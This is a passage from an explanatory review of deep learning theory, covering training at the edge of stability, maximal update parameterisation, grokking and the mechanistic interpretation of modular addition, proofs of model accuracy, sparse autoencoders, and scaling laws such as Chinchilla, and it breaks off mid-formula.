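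Cohen and colleagues compared their flows with real training runs on six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. The central flow generally stayed close to the actual parameters, while the older approximation, which ignores the oscillations, drifted away from them. The researchers also analysed RMSProp, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter and is similar to Adam, a popular optimiser for training language models. Their equations show that RMSProp moves towards regions of low curvature, where it can take larger steps. When they removed this effect from the equations, the loss fell more slowly.

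The derivation is heuristic, so its support comes from these experiments, which covered only full-batch training of small networks without momentum. The match is worse at large learning rates, for networks that replace negative numbers with zero, and for cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use. Calculating a central flow also takes far more computation than the training run it describes, so the flow is a very demanding test of an explanation but not a practical way to predict how a large run will go.

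It also takes progressive sharpening as given. One intuition for why sharpening happens comes from a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v. A small change to u changes the output in proportion to v, so the loss can become more sensitive to changes in the weights as training enlarges them. Simon and colleagues report proofs that sharpening occurs in deep linear networks, which are long chains of such multiplications, but they list a quantitative explanation for realistic networks as an open problem.

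### Settings that carry over from small networks to large ones

Probably the most useful practical result of the theory of training, mentioned in the first section, is a way to tune the learning rate on a small network and use it on a much wider one. Ordinarily this fails because the best learning rate changes with the network's width (the number of units in each layer). Theorists found the method by asking what happens as the width goes to infinity.

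One layer is enough to show the main idea. Suppose n hidden units each send a signal of about size 1 to an output. The output multiplies the signals by weights v₁ to vₙ and sums the results. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its signal, and the effects of all n changes on the output add up. Doubling the width doubles the effect of a given learning rate, so the learning rate for these weights has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep the effect the same.

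The output responds to hidden signal i in proportion to its weight vᵢ, so a gradient step changes that signal by c × vᵢ, where c depends on the learning rate for the earlier weights. Together these changes move the output by c times the sum of the squared weights. In a layer of n units, random starting weights normally have a size of about 1/√n, which keeps the initial output moderate. Their squares then add up to about 1, so c can't be much larger than 1 without changing the output too much. Each hidden signal therefore changes by only about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. At infinite width the hidden signals do not change at all, and training only recombines the features that the network had at random initialisation. Theorists can solve this case, called the lazy regime, almost completely, but it leaves out feature learning and so tends to overestimate how much data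 real networks need.

If the output weights start at about 1/n instead, their squares add up to only 1/n, and c can be as large as n. Each hidden signal then changes by about 1 at every width. The output starts close to zero but grows quickly in training. In this rich regime, even an infinitely wide network learns features. The rules of maximal update parameterisation (μP) come from applying the same reasoning to every layer of a deep network, so each layer learns at a similar rate whatever the width.

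In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used these rules to transfer settings between models. Simon and colleagues reproduce one of their results, for transformers of several widths trained on text from Wikipedia. As the models got wider, the best learning rate fell with the usual scaling but hardly changed with μP. With μP, a value tuned on a narrow model was therefore also close to the best for a wide one.

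Because real models are much narrower than the theory assumes, transfer helps only if the best settings stop changing at a width that is practical to test. Later work cited by Simon and colleagues suggests they do, because a few statistics of the network converge quickly as it widens. Theory is less settled for depth. Very deep networks can be kept stable by scaling each layer's contribution by either 1/depth or 1/√depth. Transformers reach different solutions in the two cases, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

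Theorists studying infinitely wide networks found the 1/n scaling first, in 2018, for networks with one hidden layer. Sceptics object that engineers could have found μP by experiment or with a simple model, without the heavy mathematics of infinite networks, and the few lines of arithmetic above partly support them. The arithmetic is easy once somebody has decided that the change in the hidden signals should stay constant, but the work on limits drew attention to that quantity. The objection is stronger against the full theory, which is far more elaborate than the part that engineers use.

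### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues treat the edge of stability and μP as early pieces of "learning mechanics," the general theory mentioned in the first section. They offer five lines of evidence that this theory is emerging.

Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights learns each pattern in the data separately. If a pattern has strength s, the amount p of it that the network has learned grows at the rate 2p(s − p). Starting from p = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.01, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 after about 75 steps, but needs about 230 for a pattern of strength 1. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

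Another line of research studies infinite limits of networks. Many theorists suspect that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues say this idea would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nobody could obtain in any other way.

The third line of evidence is that simple empirical laws describe some overall quantities, such as the sharpness at the edge of stability, or the loss as a function of model size and data. The fourth is that theorists can explain individual hyperparameters. Besides μP, they have a rule that doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, while halving the number of steps, leaves training with plain gradient descent nearly unchanged. The fifth is that different systems often end up alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce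 almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

The aim is a mathematical theory that starts from the equations of training and predicts how a network learns, its internal representations, its final weights and its performance. It would predict overall statistics, much as the theory of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. A mature version should greatly reduce the need for tuning and help people design datasets. Open problems include why Adam trains large language models better than plain gradient descent does, and how to calculate the exponents in the laws relating loss to size without first fitting them to data.

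Some sceptics say that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of weights and gradients is too low-level to describe it. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning needs several sciences. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (which reverse-engineers trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. Other critics want a theory of data instead, and they answer that the field needs both. They also consider the objection that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. They expect human experts to stay involved during any transition, and argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can read. The second argument is more persuasive because it holds whether people or AI systems discover the theory.

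A critic who reviewed the paper on the forum LessWrong accepted that some theory was likely, but doubted that it would be broad or useful enough to justify the title. The critic argued that the research had mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew, with μP as the main practical exception. The history of the edge of stability largely supports this, because the experiments came in 2021 and the explanations afterwards. Still, besides fitting the old observations, the central flows gave numerical values for oscillations that had looked erratic. The critic also complained that learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, and so could not be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely concede this when they write that the theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

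A few days later, after reading more of the papers, the same critic published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The critic now found parts of the work on infinite width and depth "much more interesting than I thought". In a comment on another post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, the critic was "(slightly) more positive", at least about the research behind the rich regime. Neither remark resolves the complaint about auditing.

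For safety, the main drawback of learning mechanics is its preference for average-case predictions, which can be accurate for most runs and miss the ones that fail. The edge of stability is an example. The descent lemma is a worst-case guarantee because it covers every loss function that meets its condition. Practical training violates that condition, and the central flow, which describes training much better, gives no such guarantee. At very large learning rates, real training sometimes diverges partway through, which the central flow never does. Very large spikes can also send the real parameters off the predicted path.

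A failed training run mainly wastes time and money, and engineers can see it happen. A rare harmful output from a deployed model may do damage before anyone notices it, and a theory of training at this level would do little to help predict it. Central flows treat the loss as a black box, so they describe how the learning rate limits its curvature but not how that limit affects what the network learns. Two networks could have the same loss and sharpness and still respond differently to a dangerous request.

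## A small network explained completely

To find out what calculation a network has learned, researchers have to look inside it. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and its best-known success is explaining a tiny network that does arithmetic as if on a clock face. Researchers first became interested in such networks because of the odd way they learn.

### Grokking

On a twelve-hour clock, ten plus five is three. This is called addition modulo 12, and it works the same way with any other number of hours. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of such operations, many of them modulo 97. They presented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4. They trained each network on some entries of a table and tested whether it could fill in the rest.

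Their most dramatic run trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. (Here, x divided by y is the number z for which z times y equals x modulo 97.) Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved for 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after almost a million. The researchers named this delayed generalisation "grokking". Someone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

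The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When networks trained on roughly a quarter of the table for a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one more percentage point of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. With weight decay, the penalty on large weights, networks needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training. But the network failed on a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, even when it trained on 95% of the table. It was therefore impossible to tell from a flat test score whether more training would help.

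### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The network had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them by rotation. A clock with five hours shows the method. Each number n sits at an angle of 72n degrees, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4. It then combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

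cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The result is (−0.81, 0.59), the point at 144°, which is the position of 2. This is correct, because 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 is 2 on a five-hour clock. Wrapping round needs no separate step, since a full turn leads back to the same point.

The last step scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the computed point:

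| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

If C is the angle of an answer, this score equals cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The output layer can store cos C and sin C as weights because they are fixed for each answer.

With 113 positions, neighbours are only about 3° apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one scores 0.998. The network solves this by using five circles at once. Adding 1 moves a number by 14/113 of a turn on the first circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and no wrong answer totals more than about 2.6.

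Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. A formula made only of the five cosine waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and substituting the formula for the outputs lowered the test loss. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs seriously hurt performance. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, so the parts that the explanation leaves out mostly made performance slightly worse.

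### Progress that the test score did not show

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they looked for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training, using two main measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its outputs, so it falls as the trigonometric method starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on trigonometry.

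| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | begins to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network therefore built its general method gradually, over thousands of epochs in which the test loss hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when the memorised answers disappeared. Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, which penalises large weights. The trigonometric method fits the training data with smaller weights than memorisation does, so the penalty favours it.

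This explained grokking well but did not predict it. Calculating the restricted and excluded losses requires already knowing the finished network's frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that progress measures usually work retroactively like this. Nanda and colleagues also say they could not have forecast when the jump would come. They had hoped such measures might eventually give warning of abilities that appear abruptly in language models, but theirs apply only to small networks doing this one task.

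Later research by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, did yield predictions. They treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Their theory implied that a network could also lose its ability to generalise ("ungrokking"), or generalise late and only partly ("semi-grokking"). They then produced both effects in experiments.

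The delay itself may not have much to do with trigonometry. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace it to the size of the network's weights. Training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only for weights of intermediate size, so a network that starts with large weights can fit its training data long before its weights shrink enough to generalise. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied grokked only with some form of regularisation, but the dramatic division run had no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole cause.

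### Turning an explanation into a proof

A good explanation of a network should make it easier to prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task even simpler than modular addition. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and the networks got 99.92% of them right on average.

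A transformer's attention layer takes a weighted average of information from the items in its input. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. Given 5, 12, 30 and 31, the network puts about 77% of its attention on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30. It then copies what it attends to into the output, so its answer is the largest number.

The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Knowing how the network works allows shorter proofs. Attention takes a weighted average, so a network that picks the largest number when it appears with each smaller number separately will also pick it when it appears with a mixture of them. A proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest,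 the last one in the sequence and one other. An even shorter proof relies on attention depending almost entirely on the size of each number. It groups all the sufficiently small numbers together and assumes that the one that interferes most with the correct answer is always present.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
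| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The three-number proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to try every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Although the networks are just as accurate as before, the shortest proofs give much weaker guarantees because the explanation omits part of each network.

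### Why small unexplained errors add up

No real network carries out its algorithm exactly. In the networks that find the largest number, the main pattern in the table of attention scores is simple and about 620 times as strong as the next one. The rest looks like random noise and hardly affects the answers, but a proof has to hold even if that noise does as much harm as it could.

Suppose 1,000 small errors, each of size 0.01, feed into one output. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.3, but if they all have the same sign, they total 10. Someone who cannot show why the errors cancel has to allow for 10. When that output feeds into another step with its own unexplained errors, the overestimates multiply.

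Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single layer, where the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the leftover terms combined, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Multiplying the matrices out in full solves this, but that is the lengthy calculation the proof was meant to avoid. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise in a network fails to build up. If so, better interpretability tools will not remove the obstacle, and it will get worse with every added layer.

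A follow-up returned to modular addition, where the first explanation had left a gap. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the network's middle layer outputs the sines and cosines of sums, but not how its neurons produce them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a variant whose attention layer simply averages the two points on the circle. The average lies at the angle halfway between the points, so the middle layer has to double that angle. Each neuron contributes something like a thin rectangle under a curve, and the total approximates an area:

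∫ max(0, cos(θ + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − γ)

The integral runs over a full turn. Here θ is the halfway angle, γ is the angle of a candidate answer, and each neuron has its own value of φ. The right-hand side is largest when γ is twice θ, so it is the same kind of score as in the five-hour example. The study also found that the network uses weaker waves at double the frequency, a part of the mechanism that earlier work had missed. These waves compensate when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then at the centre and has no direction.

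In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the rectangles differed from the true area by 3 to 5%. Without trying every input, they could prove only that the error was at most 48 to 70%. That bound is not vacuous, but most of the gap between it and the actual error comes from cancellation between rectangles, which they could not calculate without heavy computation.

Proofs of this kind can also settle disputes between explanations. Two earlier teams had studied networks that combine rearrangements of objects, and each claimed to have found a different algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn both accounts into proofs and got no useful bound from either. They then found structure that both teams had overlooked. For rearrangements of five objects, their own explanation guaranteed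 at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, many of which turned out not to follow the proposed algorithm closely.

Researchers more often test an explanation by altering parts of a network and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. Wu and colleagues applied such tests to a network for which one of the earlier explanations could not be true, and the results still supported that explanation. A false explanation is less likely to pass by accident when the test is a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using proofs partly because this method favours explanations that are both accurate and simple. A failed proof is less informative, because the explanation may be sound and the error estimates too crude.

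All these networks have so few possible inputs that a computer can try every one. Researchers can therefore check their proofs, but nobody needed the proofs to know how accurate the networks were. The method would become valuable for a network with too many inputs to try, provided that someone could state precisely what a correct output is.

### Looking inside large language models

Nobody has explained a large language model in anything like this detail. Instead, researchers explain how a model handles particular inputs, or look for meaningful patterns in its internal signals.

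Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* is one of the most ambitious attempts at the first. It describes how to draw an "attribution graph", a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to the model's output. The method replaces the model's middle layers, the kind that had remained a black box in the addition network, with more readable components that imitate them. The graph shows the steps in this replacement model, which may differ from those in the original. Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were successes. Even a good graph describes only one prompt, whereas the account of the addition network covers every pair of numbers.

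The main tool for the second approach has been the sparse autoencoder, another network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or an intention. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether such features help to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to train the detector. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied directly to the model's internal signals. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this result. Other practical tests had also failed, and there were signs that the method misses features.

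Two more studies support the same conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried several uses that looked promising at first, including spotting poor-quality data, and found that simpler methods did just as well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which ones the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. This is especially damaging because a researcher working on a real model has no list of true features to check against, and could easily mistake a readable set of features for a complete one.

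The field is still active. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agenda from more than two dozen researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and elsewhere. But a year later Simon and colleagues still described mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. They think a theory of training could help by making the field's basic assumptions precise and explaining why particular mechanisms form.

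### Complete explanations or useful ones

Researchers disagree about what to aim for. Some want explanations complete enough to support guarantees. Yip and colleagues argue that an account that skips the middle layers leaves room for too much unexpected behavior, so it may be useless for detecting anomalies or ruling out the worst case. An attacker can exploit the unexplained part of a network as easily as the explained part. The dispute over rearrangements also suggests that partial accounts are easy to get wrong. Both earlier teams made correct observations about individual neurons, but neither explained precisely how the neurons worked together.

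Others prefer partial explanations that help with a specific task. Kantamneni and several co-authors give one reason in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. Promising results had repeatedly misled them until they compared sparse autoencoders with a strong alternative, and the advantage disappeared. They conclude that practical applications are the main way to measure progress. Another reason is that explaining the addition network took a great deal of manual work, and a large model contains far more mechanisms that do far harder things. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network, also co-authored both the Google DeepMind report and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

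The second group has the better case when the goal is to detect a known problem. A linear probe that recognises harmful prompts can be useful even if nobody understands the rest of the model, and ordinary tests can measure how often it is right. Anthropic's graphs have sometimes revealed worrying steps in a model's reasoning that its answers did not show. But finding such a step in one prompt doesn't rule out similar steps elsewhere. Using interpretability to argue that a model is safe to release, rather than just to find faults in it, requires something closer to what the first group wants.

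Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could assume unexplained errors behave like typical noise unless there is evidence to the contrary, rather than assuming they combine in the worst way. The resulting estimates would be much closer to networks' actual accuracy and might remain useful for networks with many layers. But they would not be guarantees, because they could be wrong about a network whose errors reinforced each other, whether by chance or because someone had altered the network to make them do so.

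## Predicting a model's loss from its size and data

Engineers can often predict a large language model's loss before they train it, even though nobody can explain such a model as fully as researchers can explain the addition network. They use a scaling law, which is a formula that relates loss to a model's size, its training data or the computation spent on training it. They fit the formula to the results of small training runs. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which doubling one quantity always multiplies another by the same factor. Companies rely on scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat, although researchers still disagree about why the laws hold.

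### The first laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When only the number of parameters N held a model back, its loss followed

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million or a billion. A similar law, with an exponent of 0.095, held when only the amount of data was limiting. The shape of the network mattered much less. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

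Developers could also use these laws to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradient adds about four more operations per parameter. With the same amount of computation, a larger model therefore has to train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the computation make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

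### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computation, a model should be about 3.2 times as large and train on 3.2 times as much data. By this rule Gopher was about four times too large. To test the rule, they used roughly the same amount of computation as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

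Kaplan and colleagues' curves fitted their own data well, so the bad advice came from how they set up their experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, but Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model. A model's loss partway through that schedule is higher than it would be if the learning rate had already come down, so short training runs looked worse than they were.

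Later experiments point to other causes. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) started with a setup close to the original one and corrected it step by step. At first the best model size grew as computation to the power 0.88, which was Kaplan and colleagues' figure before they adjusted for batch size. Counting the computation in the last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Correcting the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser brought it to 0.52, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.5. The experiments reached 0.52 without lowering the learning rate at the end of training, so a badly timed decrease can't be the main reason for the disagreement.

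### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of a budget in three ways. One was to fit a single formula to all their runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' law has no equivalent of E, so it implies that a large enough model could reach a loss of zero, though they knew the curve would eventually have to flatten.

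The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of about one in seven would have a loss of 1.94. For Gopher, the size term is smaller (0.052) but the data term is much larger (0.251), and the total is 1.99.

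### How a good fit can give bad advice

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the coloured dots in one of the original paper's figures and refitted the formula. Their constants are E = 1.82, A = 482.0, a = 0.348, B = 2,085.4 and b = 0.366.

For Chinchilla, the new formula gives a loss of 1.97, within 2% of the old formula's value. But Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is about 70 under the old formula and about 20 under theirs. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods also give a best ratio of about 20.

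The recommended model size is so sensitive to small errors in the fit because the loss hardly changes near the best size. With Gopher's budget, the new formula gives a minimum loss of 1.974 at about 72 billion parameters. It gives a loss of 1.978 at 40 billion, the size the original fit recommended. That difference of 0.004 is smaller than the error in reading a loss from the colour of a dot, which was about 0.01. A formula can therefore predict losses accurately and still be wrong about the best size by almost a factor of two.

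Small errors in the exponents also matter more as computation grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why the best number of tokens per parameter stays nearly constant if a and b are nearly equal. This number is proportional to computation raised to the power (a − b)/(a + b). If computation grows 10,000-fold, the published constants more than double the recommended tokens per parameter, whereas the new constants reduce it by about a fifth.

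The original paper's fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse. One clue to the mistake was a confidence interval so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of the paper's lead researchers later confirmed that the program had stopped early.

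The corrected ratio of 20 is not universal. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better data lowers it, and it minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Smaller models cost less to run, so developers deliberately train some models far beyond this ratio.

### Predicting GPT-4's loss

The best-known forecast of a model's loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law in computation, plus a constant for the unavoidable loss, to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any early results from that run. GPT-4's final loss, measured on OpenAI's internal code that was not in the training data, was very close to the forecast.

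This impressively long extrapolation is the closest thing in deep learning to a bridge engineer using a small steel sample to predict how a large rod will behave. But OpenAI did not publish the model's size or the amount of computation, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The forecast is also a single success reported by one company, and companies have less reason to publish failed forecasts.

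Extrapolation does not always work so well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on its own data. The formula described the full set of runs well, but when it was fitted only to the runs that used less computation, its predictions for the others got worse as the gap in computation widened. Nobody has established where a scaling law stops holding.

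### Three accounts of the power law

An explanation of scaling laws could help identify those limits. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), the basic question of why a language model's loss falls as a power law is still unresolved. Researchers have proposed several answers, which attribute the power law to either the data or the network.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan linked the exponent to the geometry of the data in 2020. On this view, a network learns by filling in the gaps between its examples. If the data vary in d independent ways, halving the gaps takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 2 times as many for d = 1 and 1,024 times as many for d = 10. In the simplest case, the error is proportional to the size of the gaps and falls as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples, so it falls more slowly when the data vary in more ways.

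Another account starts from the fact that some skills or pieces of knowledge come up far more often than others. It assumes that the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^−z, much as word frequencies do under Zipf's law. A model with room for n skills does best to learn the n most common. Its remaining loss comes from the others, whose total frequency shrinks as n^−(z−1). As the amount of data D grows, rarer skills appear often enough to learn, and the number of learnable skills grows as D^(1/z). The remaining loss therefore falls as D^(−(z−1)/z).

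*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) proves a more general version of this result and compares the skills account with experiments. Measurements of text suggest that z is about 1.25, which gives exponents of 0.25 for model size and 0.20 for data. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. Dębowski points out that measured exponents differ greatly between studies, and sometimes within one study, so a derivation from the statistics of language probably cannot explain all of them.

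The third account is about how networks store information. A network seems to represent far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features have to overlap and interfere. In a space with m dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions is 1/m on average, so doubling a network's width halves the interference. On this account, the loss due to limited width falls as 1/m for a wide range of data, even if no skill is much more common than another.

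### Deriving an exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim to have solved part of an open problem in learning mechanics. They calculate the data exponent of language models from two measured properties of the text, without fitting it to training runs.

One is how much it helps to see more of the preceding text. Let H(n) be the lowest possible loss for a model that sees only the previous n tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues found that H(n) approaches its floor roughly as a power law:

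H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^−γ

The other property is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. For every pair of tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues compared how often the two occur n places apart with how often they would by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table weakens roughly as n^−β.

A model can learn about these links only from its training data. With P training tokens, chance variation in the counts is about 1/√P, just as the error in an opinion poll shrinks with the square root of the number of people asked. The model can detect a link at distance n only if n^−β is larger than this noise. The greatest distance it can use is therefore

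n* ∝ P^(1/2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues then assume that a deep network quickly learns to make good use of everything within this distance. Its loss is then close to H(n*), and substituting n* into the first formula gives

L − H(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/2β)

They tested the result on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
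|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/2β | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent in training runs (95% interval, eight smallest datasets) | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |

For TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much data (2^1.76) and lowers the part of the loss above the floor by about 20%.

The agreement is good, and neither γ nor β is estimated from how the loss falls as the training data grow. The assumption about fast learning also held for the short distances that Cagnetta and colleagues could measure, where the loss approached its floor faster than the overall scaling law. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different values of n will coincide after rescaling with γ and β, and they mostly did. But for a LLaMA-style network trained on TinyStories, the curves lined up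 best with a β of about 0.65, well below the measured value.

The measurements have weaknesses. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained language models because there are too many possible contexts to count. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. However, the value for WikiText rests on only three points. For TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as larger datasets are included, to between 0.149 and 0.175 with twelve datasets. The theory predicts this kind of breakdown once the usable distance approaches the longest context the model can read.

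The theory covers only the case where data are the bottleneck, so it does not predict what happens when developers enlarge the model. It also does not predict the coefficients, which are needed to forecast the actual loss. The basic network in these experiments had 98 million parameters, and the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. Cagnetta and colleagues say the most pressing question about context length is whether the theory applies at that scale.

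### Exponents that may not depend on the text

In June 2026, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argued for almost the opposite view. They propose that the exponents are the same for a wide range of texts and architectures, and that only the coefficients vary:

L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

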